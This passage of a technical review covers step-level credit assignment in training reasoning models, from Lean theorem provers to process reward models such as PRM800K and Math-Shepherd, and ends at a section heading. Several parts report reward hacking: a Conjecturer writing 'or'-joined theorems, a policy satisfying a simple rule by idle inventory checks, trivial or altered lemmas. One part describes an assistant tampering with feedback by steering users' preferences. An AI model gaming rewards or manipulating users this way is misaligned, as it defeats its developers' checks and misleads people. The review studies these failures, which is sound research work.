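Many tactics may fit a goal, so a prover has to judge which ones leave goals it can prove. An early method for this comes from Lample, Lachaux and colleagues (2022), in *HyperTree Proof Search for Neural Theorem Proving*. Their policy proposes tactics, and a critic estimates the chance of proving each goal. A proved goal has a value of 1, and a goal on which every proposed tactic fails has a value of 0. Since a tactic only helps if the prover can prove every goal it leaves, its value is the product

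v(tactic) = v(goal 1) · v(goal 2) · …

For example, a proof by induction on k that n ≤ m implies n + k ≤ m + k leaves two goals, the case k = 0 and the step from k to k + 1. If the critic gives these goals chances of 0.9 and 0.5 of being proved, the value of induction is their product, 0.45. A tactic that leaves a single goal with a chance of 0.6 would have a higher value. Once the prover has proved the case k = 0, the value of induction rises to 0.5.

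Multiplying the chances is correct only if they are independent, which Lample and colleagues assume "for simplicity". Suppose the prover can prove both goals if it finds a certain library theorem and neither if it doesn't, and it has a 50% chance of finding the theorem. The true chance of proving both goals is then 50%, but the product is 25%.

The product can also be too high. A prover trying to prove that some whole number x satisfies both x > 5 and x² = 16 can leave x blank (a metavariable in Lean) and work on two goals. Each is easy alone, with x = 6 for the first and x = 4 for the second, so the product is close to 1 even though no number satisfies both. Lample and colleagues therefore check which goals depend on each other and separate only those that don't.

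These values guide the search but are not rewards for the policy, which learns by imitating tactics from finished proofs. On 160 mathematical identities, the system proved 78.1% when it imitated only the shortest proof of every goal it had solved, and 40.6% when it imitated all the proofs it had found for those goals. Imitating only the shortest proofs of the main theorems gave 71.3%, so training on goals solved along the way helped here. In Metamath, an older proof system, it helped slightly on one set of theorems and hurt on another. Removing the critic lowered the score on the identities from 78.1% to 65.6%.

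### From a draft with gaps to a joined proof

*DeepSeek-Prover-V2* (Ren, Shao and colleagues, 2025) introduced an open model of the same name in April 2025. The model divides proofs into larger pieces than single tactics. Its training data come from a four-step pipeline.

1. DeepSeek-V3, a general language model, works out a proof in ordinary language and drafts it in Lean. The draft is a series of intermediate statements, each with the placeholder `sorry` where its proof should be.
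2. The pipeline turns each gap into a separate theorem. It replaces the conclusion of the original theorem with the intermediate statement and adds the earlier statements as assumptions.
3. A smaller prover with 7 billion parameters tries to prove these theorems.
4. If it proves them all, the pipeline puts the proofs into the gaps, which completes the proof of the original theorem.

A draft for the 360 problem might contain three statements. The first two are the remaining goals from the earlier example, which describe the divisors that are multiples of 6 by their exponents and count them. The third states that 360 therefore has 12 such divisors. Proving the third takes only a short substitution if the first two are assumed, but without them it is the same as solving the original problem.

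The assumptions also make it risky to count a single solved gap as progress. If the first statement were false, the prover might still prove the third from it, but that proof would be worthless because nobody could fill the first gap.

Ren and colleagues use the solved pieces in two ways. First, they collect problems that the small prover could not solve as a whole but whose pieces it could all solve separately. They join the pieces into a complete proof of each problem and attach it to DeepSeek-V3's reasoning, which gives them hundreds of worked examples for training the main model before reinforcement learning.

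Second, DeepSeek-Prover-V2 adds the separate theorems to the curriculum, each in two versions, one with the earlier statements as assumptions and one without. In each round, the prover attempts the unsolved problems, and the proofs that Lean accepts become examples for it to imitate in the next round. A hard theorem can therefore contribute to training through its easier parts, even if no attempt at the whole theorem succeeds.

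### What the reinforcement learning rewards

The reinforcement learning stage uses GRPO with 256 theorems per update and 32 attempts at each. An attempt gets a reward of 1 if Lean accepts the whole proof and 0 otherwise, so correct lemmas in a failed proof get no reward.

Early in training, Ren and colleagues also used a consistency reward, because the model's proofs often departed from the plan in its own reasoning. This reward penalised proofs that left out planned lemmas. They report that it improved accuracy, especially on theorems that need many steps. But the reward depends only on whether the planned lemmas appear in the proof, so it gives no partial credit for proving one of them and does not measure whether the plan was good.

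DeepSeek-Prover-V2 therefore uses subgoals mainly to create training data, not to reward steps. Each subgoal in the curriculum is a new problem with its own outcome. The model learns to prove similar statements by proving it, but the step that produced the subgoal in the longer proof gets no credit.

The largest version, with 671 billion parameters, achieved the best published results of its time on several benchmarks.

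| Benchmark | Problems solved | Attempts per problem |
|---|---|---|
| MiniF2F-test (244 problems, mostly from school competitions) | 82.4% | 32 |
| MiniF2F-test | 88.9% | 8,192 |
| ProofNet-test (186 undergraduate problems) | 37.1% | 1,024 |
| PutnamBench (658 university competition problems) | 7.4% | 1,024 |

Results on the 244 validation problems of MiniF2F, which were part of the curriculum, suggest how much of this was due to subgoals. DeepSeek-V3 and the small prover had solved 220 of them during curriculum training. The final model solved only 2 of the remaining 24, even with 8,192 attempts at each. But Ren and colleagues report no training run without subgoals, so the exact contribution of subgoals is unknown.

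Later provers did much better. *LongCat-Flash-Prover* (2026), from the Chinese company Meituan, solved 97.1% of MiniF2F-test with 72 attempts per problem. Drafting lemmas first helped it find more proofs; with 32 attempts, it solved 28.9% of PutnamBench that way, compared with 10.4% by writing whole proofs. *Seed-Prover 1.5*, from the Chinese company ByteDance, had already solved 88% of PutnamBench in December 2025, using much more compute (10 GPU-days per problem).

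### Rewarding tactics that Lean accepts

Since Lean reports where a proof goes wrong, it can also supply step rewards with almost no extra computation. Kim and Yun (2026), in *Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean*, give every tactic in a complete proof a score of 1. In a failed proof, the tactics before the first error score −0.05, and the faulty tactic and everything after it score −0.1. They subtract the group's success rate from each score and add the result to the GRPO advantage of the tactic's first token, which usually determines the kind of tactic.

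If one proof in four succeeds, this adds 0.75 for each tactic in the successful proof, −0.30 for each sound tactic in a failed proof and −0.35 for each faulty tactic. If every proof fails, sound tactics get −0.05 and faulty ones −0.1. A group with no successful proof therefore still gives a signal, but it discourages sound tactics as well, though less strongly than faulty ones.

The table shows the percentage of problems that a 7-billion-parameter prover, STP-Lean, solved with 32 and 64 attempts after different kinds of training.

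| Training | MiniF2F, 32 | MiniF2F, 64 | ProofNet, 32 | ProofNet, 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome only (GRPO) | 55.7 | 57.9 | 17.4 | 19.0 |
| With tactic scores, same penalty for sound and faulty tactics | 57.7 | 58.7 | 17.6 | 18.1 |
| With tactic scores, different penalties | 57.1 | 59.2 | 18.6 | 19.0 |

In three of the four columns, the full method beats GRPO by about one point, which is close to the variation between repeated tests. On MiniF2F, most of the gain remained when sound and faulty tactics in failed proofs got the same penalty. The benefit may therefore come more from putting extra weight on the first token of each tactic than from using Lean to check individual tactics.

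That verdict is also a poor measure of whether a tactic was a good choice. Committing to the false goal "n is a multiple of 4" causes no error, so it would score the same as a tactic that advances the proof. Kim and Yun acknowledge that a sound tactic may not help finish the proof.

### Rewarding lemmas that make the goal simpler

Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Goedel-Code-Prover*, reward the choice of lemmas directly. Their 8-billion-parameter model proves that computer programs meet their specifications. It breaks a goal G into lemmas L₁ to L_k and writes a proof of G that uses all of them. The reward is

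S = valid · max(1 − d̄ / d(G), 0), where d̄ = T · log Σ exp(d(L_i)/T)

"Valid" is 1 if Lean confirms that the lemmas imply G and random tests find no counterexample to any lemma, and 0 otherwise. The difficulty d is the number of logical and program operators in a statement. The value d̄ is a smooth version of the largest d among the lemmas, and T sets how smooth it is.

One of their examples is a program that finds the only number in a list that appears once. The goal has 18 operators, and the model splits it into two lemmas, with 7 and 8 operators. With T = 1, d̄ is 8.3 and the reward is 1 − 8.3/18 = 0.54. A lemma that restates the goal would also have 18 operators, so the reward would be 0. Adding a trivial lemma to the restatement wouldn't help, because d̄ depends mostly on the harder lemma.

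GRPO uses this reward only to train the model to propose lemmas. The model learns to prove them by imitating successful proofs, because Li and colleagues found that when they trained on both rewards together, the lemma reward dominated and proving skill stagnated.

The model solved 62.0% of 427 tasks, compared with 23.8% for the best other prover, though the comparison did not control for computation. To see which parts mattered, Li and colleagues swapped in other models on Verina, a set of 189 of these tasks.

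| Model proposing lemmas | Model proving them | Tasks solved (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None (whole proofs) | Gemini-3-Flash | 19.6 |
| GPT-5.2-Pro | Gemini-3-Flash | 54.4 |
| Goedel-Code-Prover | Gemini-3-Flash | 58.2 |
| GPT-5.2-Pro | Goedel-Code-Prover | 59.2 |
| Goedel-Code-Prover | Goedel-Code-Prover | 68.8 |

Introducing lemmas raised the score by 35 points even when neither model had trained on the lemma reward. With equal search budgets, reinforcement learning added only 1.1 to 3.2 points to the model trained solely by imitation, based on a single training run. Most of SCRL's gain similarly came from the questions in the prompt, and little came from rewarding the answers separately.

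Counting operators is also a crude way to measure difficulty. Fermat's Last Theorem has a very short statement, but mathematicians took more than 350 years to prove it. However, the count worked well for the program-checking tasks. Given one Verina task that the model solved and one it didn't, a score based on these counts ranked the solved one as easier about 90% of the time.

### Correct lemmas that don't help

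A proved lemma is correct no matter how the policy found it. Two errors cannot cancel out, as they did in SCRL's triangle problem, and the lemma can go into a larger proof without further checking. But the proof only guarantees the formal statement. Lean defines 1/0 as 0, for example, so a careless translation may change a theorem's meaning. A policy may also change the theorem or add its own axioms, so *LongCat-Flash-Prover* compares each finished proof with the original statement.

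Lean also cannot check whether a lemma is worth proving. If every proved lemma earned a point, a policy could collect points by proving 1 = 1, then 2 = 2, and so on. *Optimizing the Cost-Quality Tradeoff of Agentic Theorem Provers in Lean* (2026) tries to prevent this with a prompt that forbids redundant lemmas and lemmas that restate the assumptions.

*Seed-Prover 1.5* builds such rules into a reward. It trains one model to draft lemmas and another to prove them. A draft gets +1 if it has at least three lemmas, Lean accepts its structure, and a language model judge rates its quality highly enough. Otherwise it gets −1. The judge rejects drafts with false, trivial or circular lemmas, and lowers the score if the main proof doesn't use every lemma.

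The judge's instructions describe one way to disguise a restatement. To prove a theorem R, a draft proves an easy fact P and then adds the lemma "P implies R". Lean accepts this, but the second lemma is as hard to prove as R. Splitting "P and Q" into separate lemmas for P and Q is acceptable because the main proof shows how the parts fit together.

The model that proves the lemmas receives a reward of +1 for a complete proof and −1 otherwise. It solved 359 of the 660 PutnamBench problems by itself. The full system, which also drafts lemmas and searches for longer, solved 580. This comparison does not isolate the effect of the reward for drafts.

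Bailey, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance*, tested what happens without a judge of usefulness. They started from the 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek-Prover-V2 and tried to solve as many as possible of 3,323 fixed theorems. For each unsolved one, a model called the Conjecturer writes a simpler, related theorem, and the prover attempts it eight times. The Conjecturer's reward is

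R = (1 − s) · g

where s is the prover's solve rate on the new theorem and g is a judge's score for its relevance and clarity. The reward is 0 if the prover never succeeds or if the theorem is among the easiest 30%.

Without the judge, the Conjecturer learned to write long theorems that joined several statements with "or". More than 80% of its theorems eventually had this form, compared with less than 10% of the original ones. The prover solved many more of the new theorems than with the judge, but fewer of the originals. Curves fitted to the results predict that it would eventually solve 65.5% of the originals without the judge and 67.1% with it. This 1.6-point gap is not much larger than the 1.1-point uncertainty in the fits, but the version with the judge was ahead throughout training. When the Conjecturer had neither the judge nor an unsolved theorem to work from, its theorems did not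 help at all, although many were difficult and provable.

The full method eventually solved more of the original theorems than the 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek-Prover-V2 did with four attempts at each. But its judge is a language model that stays fixed during training, and Bailey and colleagues expect a fixed judge to be insufficient for the hardest problems. They suggest training the judge to recognise which new theorems soon lead to a solution of the original. *CompassPlay* (2026) tests a reward that doesn't use a judge. It compares the direction in which a new theorem would change the prover's parameters with the direction in which the verified proof of a related theorem would change them, and gives a higher reward the more closely the two agree.

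## PRM800K and Math-Shepherd: training a model to score steps

A proof assistant can list the remaining goals only if the problem has a formal statement. For solutions in ordinary language, the main alternative to posing subproblems during training is a process reward model (PRM). Developers label a large set of steps once and train a model to predict the labels. The PRM can then score every step of a new rollout without completions, milestone questions or a reference solution.

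Training usually minimises the cross-entropy

loss = −Σ [ y_t · log r_t + (1 − y_t) · log(1 − r_t) ]

where y_t is the label of step t (1 for good, 0 for bad) and r_t is the PRM's score, between 0 and 1. If 70% of similar steps have the label 1, the loss is lowest at a score of 0.7. Random labelling mistakes therefore mostly make the scores less extreme. But if the labels are always wrong for one kind of step, the PRM learns to misjudge that kind of step.

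### Right answers with wrong reasoning

In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) compared supervising answers with supervising steps on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. They measured the final-answer error, which is the share of problems with a wrong answer. They also measured the reasoning error, which is the share of correct-answer solutions that contain at least one wrong step, and estimated it by having people check solutions to 200 problems for each model.

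The table shows both errors, in percent, for a model with 70 billion parameters. The model wrote 96 solutions to each problem, and the team picked one by majority vote or with a reward model.

| The model learned to imitate | Choice among 96 solutions | Final-answer error | Reasoning error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its own solutions with correct answers | Majority vote | 23.5 | 19.8 |
| Solutions written by people | Majority vote | 22.3 | 11.4 |
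| Its own solutions with correct answers | Outcome reward model | 16.6 | 12.4 |
| Solutions written by people | Outcome reward model | 14.8 | 4.4 |
| Solutions written by people | PRM | 14.1 | 3.5 |

With majority voting, the two ways of training gave almost the same final-answer error, but the reasoning error was much higher for the model that learned only from correct answers. That kind of training needs far less supervision, since each question requires only an answer of one to four tokens instead of a worked solution of several hundred. The reasoning error rates are approximate because the raters often disagreed. The 19.8% rate would fall to 7.9% if a mistake counted only when both raters found it, and rise to 31.7% if one rater were enough.

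To label steps for the PRM, annotators looked for the first major mistake in a solution, meaning a step that states something incorrect or that the solver would have to undo to reach the correct solution. All earlier steps count as correct, and the mistake and everything after it count as incorrect. In rollout B on the 360 problem, the factorisation would be labelled correct, and the count of all divisors and the final multiplication would be labelled incorrect. The team kept 9,856 step labels on 1,560 solutions, after discarding about a fifth of the data because annotators disagreed too often or the problem was ambiguous.

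The outcome reward model was surprisingly good at reducing reasoning errors, although it had learned only to predict whether the final answer was right. Its predictions matched the human step labels on 85% of steps, but matched the outcome labels it was trained on for only 77%. Uesato and colleagues suspect that recognising a correct step is easier for a model than working out the answer. They warn that this may not hold in other domains, because in simple mathematics wrong steps rarely lead to the right answer.

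### PRM800K: people look for the first mistake

OpenAI repeated the comparison using harder problems and about 80 times as many labels. In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) had people label the steps of solutions that a model based on GPT-4 wrote for competition problems from the MATH dataset. Their dataset, PRM800K, has about 800,000 step labels on 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems.

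Labellers marked each step as positive, negative or neutral, using neutral for ambiguous cases such as a valid step that is a poor suggestion. They stopped at the first negative step, so in rollout B they would mark the factorisation positive and the count of all divisors negative, and leave the multiplication unlabelled. Lightman and colleagues say that stopping there keeps the comparison with outcome labels simple, since the step labels add only the location of the first mistake in a wrong solution. They say it also limits the labelling work, since without an answer to check against, deciding whether a solution is correct takes as much work as finding its first mistake.

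The labellers saw the correct final answer but no reference solution, because a reference might have biased them towards one approach. So a solution that counts the divisors of 60 could get a positive label on every step, which is hard to guarantee with milestones.

The team selected "convincing wrong-answer" solutions for labelling, which had a wrong final answer but a high score from the current PRM. The PRM must have misjudged at least one step in each. Most randomly chosen solutions contained obvious mistakes, so labelling them would have been a poor use of the labellers' time. The team labelled solutions in ten rounds and retrained the PRM between rounds, so that each round targeted the latest PRM's weaknesses. Although only 14.2% of the labelled solutions ended in a correct answer, 73.1% of the labelled steps were correct.

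To test the PRM, Lightman and colleagues had it choose among 1,860 solutions to each of 500 MATH problems. A solution's score is the product of its step scores. If the three steps of rollout D scored 0.95, 0.9 and 0.1, the solution would score 0.09. The PRM chose a correct solution for 78.2% of the problems. That is about 8% better than with outcome supervision, according to *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023). On 234 questions from recent science and mathematics exams, with 100 solutions each, the PRM reached 72.9%, the outcome model 63.8% and majority voting 61.3%.

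This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of step labels, because the outcome model trained on different solutions, about ten times as many and without the bias towards wrong answers. Lightman and colleagues therefore ran a smaller experiment in which the large PRM replaced the human labellers. They trained small reward models on identical solutions with three kinds of labels: the large PRM's labels for each step, its label for the whole solution, and a check of the final answer. Step labels worked best at every dataset size. The large PRM's whole-solution labels also worked better than the answer check, probably because the answer check accepts correct answers with wrong reasoning. In the same setup, selecting convincing wrong answers made labelling about 2.6 times as efficient as choosing solutions at random.

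The large PRM still missed subtle mistakes. In one problem, Alice and Bob each have a bag with one ball in each of five colours. Alice moves a random ball to Bob's bag, Bob moves a random ball back, and the question is how likely the bags are to end up with the same contents. The PRM accepted a solution that counted five ways to return the same colour, one per colour, out of 30 possibilities, for a probability of 1/6. But Bob has two balls of the colour he received, so there are ten ways and the probability is 1/3.

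### The argument that step supervision is safer

Lightman and colleagues also argue that process supervision helps with AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems do what people intend. They expect it to produce reasoning that people can follow, because it rewards steps that people have approved. They consider it safer to reward good reasoning directly than to use results as a stand-in for it, since a model may learn to get the right results through bad reasoning. Safety methods often make a model perform worse, a loss known as an alignment tax. Process supervision performed better than rewarding results, so they call its tax negative and hope that this will encourage developers to adopt it.

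Their experiments tested only the last part of this argument, and only in mathematics. The model that wrote the solutions stayed fixed, and the reward models only chose among its solutions. Step labels made these choices more accurate, but the experiments didn't test whether a policy trained on such scores would reason more clearly or exploit its reward less often.

Uesato and colleagues make a more specific argument about tampering, in which a model influences its own feedback. Suppose an assistant learns from the total satisfaction that users report over many conversations. It could then gain by steering users towards preferences that are easier to satisfy. If people instead rate each action by itself, an action earns nothing from the way it changes later ratings. The argument relies on giving steps no credit for their effect on later steps, which was a drawback in SciWalker.

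They describe these safety benefits as not yet empirically validated. The closest evidence is their own finding that reasoning errors were more common after training on final answers. They also point out that the written steps need not match the network's internal computation, so approving the steps may not mean approving the actual reasoning. The benefits also don't automatically carry over to PRMs trained on other kinds of labels. If a step counts as good because it tends to lead to the right answer, the feedback depends on outcomes, even though every step has its own score.

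### Math-Shepherd: labels from completions

That is how Math-Shepherd labels steps. Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Math-Shepherd*, defined the quality of a step as its potential to lead to the correct answer. A language model, the completer, finishes the solution N times from the state after the step, and a program checks the answers. These are the same continuation subproblems that VinePPO uses for its credits, but here their results become training data for a PRM. There are two versions of the label:

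- hard label = 1 if at least one completion is correct, otherwise 0
- soft label = number of correct completions / N

The team used eight completions per step to label about 170,000 solutions to GSM8K problems and 270,000 to MATH problems, without anyone having to read the steps.

Neither label measures whether the step itself is correct. Suppose the completer is given rollout A's first step, the false factorisation 360 = 2²·3²·5. Seven completions build on the error and answer 8, while the eighth corrects it and answers 12. Now suppose a weaker completer is given the first two steps of rollout D, which are both correct. In all eight attempts, it adds the numbers of choices and answers 7.

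| Step | Correct? | Completions that reach 12 | Hard label | Soft label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: 360 = 2²·3²·5 | No | 1 of 8 | 1 | 0.125 |
| D: 3, 2 and 2 choices | Yes | 0 of 8 | 0 | 0 |

Both labels rank the false step above the true one.

More completions make soft labels more precise, but they can make hard labels worse. If each completion succeeds with probability q, the hard label is 1 with probability 1 − (1 − q)^N. For a wrong step that the completer repairs 10% of the time, this probability is 34% with four completions, 57% with eight and 99.9% with 64. A PRM trained on hard labels therefore learns to predict whether a best-of-N prover, like the one Setlur and colleagues used, would succeed from the step, not whether the step is correct. As with that prover, the signal disappears on easy problems because almost every step gets the label 1.

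Wang and colleagues observed this effect when they checked 160 steps from GSM8K by hand. With four completions per step from a 70-billion-parameter completer, 86% of the hard labels were correct. Accuracy fell with more completions, which the team attributes to wrong steps being labeled 1. Soft labels moved closer to the human labels as the number of completions grew, but the PRMs trained on the two kinds of labels performed about equally well.

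The quality of the labels also depends on the completer. Larger completers gave better labels, and so did completers trained on the questions in the test. The second result is a little surprising, because a completer that has memorized the answer can reach it even from a wrong step.

Steps can be labeled from a reference solution without any completions. An older rule counts a step as correct if its intermediate results match a step in the reference, and it labeled 75.0% of the 160 steps correctly. SPARE, a more recent method, also aligns steps with a reference solution. As with milestones, it is difficult to handle valid steps that have no counterpart in the reference.

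Math-Shepherd was better at choosing among 256 solutions than both majority voting and an outcome reward model. For a 67-billion-parameter DeepSeek model on 500 MATH problems, it reached 47.0%, compared with 45.4% for voting and 45.3% for the outcome model. It also beat a PRM trained on PRM800K. Wang and colleagues suggest this was because they had four times as much data and because PRM800K contains solutions by GPT-4, which differ from those of the models they tested.

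### Finding the first mistake

Choosing the solution with the right answer is an indirect test of a PRM, since a solution can have the right answer and wrong steps. *ProcessBench* (2024) tests the detection of mistakes directly. It has 3,400 solutions in which people marked the earliest wrong step, if there was one. The PRM has to name that step or report that all steps are correct. The score, F1, combines the accuracy on faulty solutions with the accuracy on correct ones:

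F1 = 2 · faulty · correct / (faulty + correct)

A PRM that approves every step gets an F1 of 0 because it finds no mistakes. The usual summary is the average F1 over four problem sets, from GSM8K to the olympiad-level Omni-MATH.

The benchmark also shows that, on hard problems, a correct final answer is a poor guide to whether the reasoning is sound. Among its solutions with a correct final answer, the share with a wrong step is 3.5% on GSM8K, 18.8% on MATH, 32.2% on OlympiadBench and 51.8% on Omni-MATH. The outcome model's success in reducing reasoning errors on GSM8K may therefore not extend to harder problems.

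Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, used both tests to compare sources of labels. They trained separate PRMs from the same 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on completion labels, on the judgments of a 72-billion-parameter language model, and on PRM800K. The table's last column gives average accuracy across seven benchmarks when the PRM chose among eight solutions to each problem.

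| Source of labels | Training samples | ProcessBench F1 | Best-of-8 accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completions, Math-Shepherd's data | 440,000 | 28.9 | 64.3 |
| Completions, the team's own data | 860,000 | 40.1 | 65.9 |
| Language model as judge | 860,000 | 46.5 | 65.3 |
| People (PRM800K) | 264,000 | 56.5 | 64.9 |

Human labels were by far the best for finding mistakes, even though their dataset was the smallest and covered only MATH problems. The second and third rows use the same solutions, so the 6.4-point gain between them comes from the labels alone. The larger set of completion labels was best for choosing solutions. That fits Math-Shepherd's advantage over PRM800K, since completion labels measure the chance of reaching the right answer. But the differences in this column are small, and none of the PRMs beat majority voting, which scored 66.2%.

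The weakness of completion labels is clearest on hard problems. On OlympiadBench, the PRM trained on the team's own completions found the first mistake in 12.7% of the faulty solutions and approved only 41.3% of the correct ones. The PRM trained on human labels found the first mistake in 35.7% and approved 87.3%. One likely reason is that completions often fail on hard problems even after a correct step, as in the example of rollout D.

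Zhang and colleagues got better data by combining two automatic sources. Their consensus filter keeps a solution only if the completions and the language model judge agree on where the mistake is. About 40% of the 860,000 samples passed. Training on these samples gave a much better ProcessBench score than training on all the completion labels, and about the same score as training on all the judge's labels. Hard and soft labels performed about equally well before filtering, but hard labels were clearly better afterward, perhaps because a correct step on a hard problem can have a soft label close to 0.

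More recent work has not overturned this ranking. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision*, a survey from August 2026, notes that automatic step labels can still be worse than human labels or a language model's judgments, and that consensus filtering helps. Another approach, used in *Verifiable Counterfactual Supervision for Process Reward Models* (2026), is to build faulty chains of reasoning with symbolic verification, so that the position of the first mistake is known from the start.

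The best PRMs have improved a lot on ProcessBench. The next table shows average scores that Zhang, Jiao and colleagues (2026) compiled for their own comparison in *GPRM*.

| Model | Type | Average F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Math-Shepherd-7B | PRM, completion labels | 31.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B-PRM800K | PRM, human labels | 56.5 |
| GPT-4o | General model with a prompt | 61.9 |
| GenPRM-7B | PRM that writes an analysis first | 74.3 |
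| GPRM-4B | PRM that writes an analysis first | 74.3 |
| GPRM-14B | PRM that writes an analysis first | 75.8 |
| o1-mini | Reasoning model with a prompt | 87.9 |

The largest gains came from PRMs that write out their reasoning before judging a step. But o1-mini, a general reasoning model from 2024, scored well above all of them without special training for the task. Differences of a few points between scores from different papers mean little. For example, Skywork-PRM-7B, an older PRM, averages 42.1 in this comparison but 37.3 in *SPRM* (2026).

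### Mistakes that later steps repair

PRM800K's labels end at the first mistake, but modern reasoning models often correct their own mistakes. A PRM trained on these labels has no examples of successful corrections. Two methods from 2026 address this problem.

Gan, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation*, have the PRM estimate two probabilities for each step. The break probability α is the chance that the step introduces a mistake into valid reasoning. The repair probability β is the chance that it fixes an earlier mistake. If p_t is the probability that the reasoning is valid after step t, then

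p_t = p_(t−1) · (1 − α_t) + (1 − p_(t−1)) · β_t

with p_0 = 1. The step's score is p_t.

Suppose a rollout on the 360 problem starts with the false factorisation, corrects it, and then finishes correctly.

| Step | α | β | p after the step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 360 = 2²·3²·5 | 0.90 | – | 0.10 |
| "That is only 180, so 360 = 2³·3²·5" | 0.05 | 0.80 | 0.82 |
| 3·2·2 = 12 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.78 |

The score falls after the mistake and recovers after the correction. An ordinary PRM can also give the second step a high score, but its training doesn't connect that score to the earlier ones.

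This connection also lets the PRM learn from easily collected outcome labels. The last value of p should be close to 1 if the final answer is right and close to 0 if it is wrong. That value depends on every α and β, so an error in it changes the estimates for earlier steps too. The PRM probably learns the repair probabilities mostly from these outcome labels, because the human labels stop before any repair could happen. To reduce the number of lucky answers, Gan and colleagues used outcome labels that a language model judge had filtered.

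They trained a 4-billion-parameter PRM using only 20% of PRM800K. It improved results over Qwen2.5-Math-PRM, the 7-billion-parameter model from the consensus-filtering work, by 5.6% on average when guiding a search and by 2.1% when providing rewards for reinforcement learning. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM was still better at finding the first mistake on ProcessBench.

To judge a step, GPRM instead reads the whole solution, along with the problem and its own verdicts on the earlier steps. It then writes an analysis of whether the step fits the earlier ones, whether later steps use it reasonably, whether it is valid in itself, and whether it still helps solve the problem. The analysis ends with a verdict of correct or incorrect. GPRM was trained first on a stronger model's analyses of solutions with deliberately inserted errors, and then with GRPO on difficult cases from PRM800K.

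Seeing the later steps mainly helps with detours. A line such as "try b = 0" looks wrong in a problem about multiples of 6, but it is harmless if the next line rejects it. The model put the first mistake in the wrong place in 37.6% of cases without the later steps and in 15.7% with them. Using the later steps requires no extra completions in training, because every rollout is finished before scoring starts. But a search that chooses one step at a time has to finish each candidate solution before GPRM can judge the next step. GPRM also has to write an analysis for every step, whereas an ordinary PRM scores a whole solution in one pass.

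### DM-PRM: one yes/no question per step

Labels are unnecessary if an existing model can already judge steps. In *Credit Assignment Has Been Addressed via Decision Models*, Fan, Zheng and colleagues (2026) use Jev 1.13, a commercial "decision model" that answers yes/no questions with probabilities instead of text. They send it the log of a finished rollout and ask, for each step, whether that step made progress towards completing the task. Their method, DM-PRM, uses one question text per environment and doesn't train the scorer further.

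The probability p becomes a credit through a comparison with the other steps in the group:

credit = (p − mean) / max(std, 0.1)

Here the mean and standard deviation cover all steps of all rollouts on the same task. DM-PRM multiplies the credit by a weight and adds the result to the advantage from GRPO or another algorithm. As with SciWalker's rewards, a step gets credit only for itself. DM-PRM still assigns credit when every rollout in a group fails, as happened in 9 of the first 16 groups on ALFWorld's household tasks and in 14 of 16 on WebShop, a simulated shop.

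The table shows the success rates (%) of a policy with 1.5 billion parameters. GiGPO and GraphGPO are methods related to GRPO that already assign credit to each step separately.

| Environment | Algorithm | Without DM-PRM | With DM-PRM |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld, familiar rooms | GRPO | 66.3 | 90.0 |
| ALFWorld, new rooms | GRPO | 63.7 | 92.9 |
| WebShop | GRPO | 59.1 | 72.2 |
| ALFWorld, familiar rooms | GiGPO | 86.3 | 91.3 |
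| WebShop | GiGPO | 66.1 | 69.6 |
| ALFWorld, familiar rooms | GraphGPO | 88.6 | 94.0 |
| WebShop | GraphGPO | 73.8 | 75.9 |

The gains were much smaller for the two algorithms that already assign credit to individual steps. In a control experiment, a simple rule replaced the decision model and rewarded every valid action that had an effect and did not repeat an earlier one. After 60 updates, the policy solved only 11.4% of the tasks in familiar rooms, compared with 37.1% for GRPO and 72.1% for DM-PRM. It had learned to look around and check its inventory, which satisfied the rule but did not help complete the task.

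Good judgments of steps can still lead to bad credit assignment. An untrained policy usually buys the wrong product in WebShop, so purchases averaged a score of only 0.08, compared with 0.46 for searches. With the formula above, the policy learned to search more and buy less. In a pilot run, purchases fell from 39 to 23 per 128 episodes within three updates. Fan and colleagues fixed this by comparing purchases only with other purchases and searches only with other searches. Anyone applying the method to a new environment has to check for this problem first.

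Each log also includes the rollout's outcome, so the scores are not independent of it. On ALFWorld, though, the outcome explained only 7% of the variation in scores, while the kind of step explained 39%. The experiments cover one small policy in two environments and no mathematics, where judging a step may be harder than noticing that an agent has returned to an empty cupboard. Fan and colleagues also don't know what data the decision model was trained on, so that data may have included these environments.

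### The cost of a labelled step

The prices are easiest to compare for a fixed amount of work, such as the 800,000 steps of PRM800K.

| Source of labels | One step | 800,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| People | 10 seconds of reading (assumed) | 2,200 hours |
| Completions, as in Math-Shepherd | 8 completions | 6.4 million completions |
| Claude Sonnet 5 as judge | $0.001 to $0.003 | $860 to $2,200 |
| Decision model, as in DM-PRM | $0.00004 | $31 |

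The ten seconds are only an illustration, and probably too low for competition mathematics. The judge's prices come from a test where Fan and colleagues paid $10.70 to $27.20 per 1,000 solutions. The table assumes ten steps per solution, close to PRM800K's average. The decision model's price comes from ALFWorld, where scoring cost $0.039 per 1,000 steps and less than $20 for a whole training run. On the solutions the judge scored, the decision model cost $0.06 to $0.73 per 1,000 solutions. These figures compare cost and speed, not accuracy.

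A PRM needs labels only once, whereas VinePPO needs new completions at every update. But a PRM becomes less useful as the policy changes. When Wang and colleagues used Math-Shepherd to choose among a 7-billion-parameter model's solutions to MATH problems, it reached 37.3% accuracy, compared with 35.1% for majority voting. After they trained the model with Math-Shepherd's scores, majority voting did better, with 42.3% to Math-Shepherd's 41.1%. They suspect that the original PRM was no longer good enough for the improved model. Updating a PRM to match the policy requires labelling the policy's new solutions, and with PRM800K's method, people would have to do that each time.

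## PURE: what happens when a model is trained against step scores

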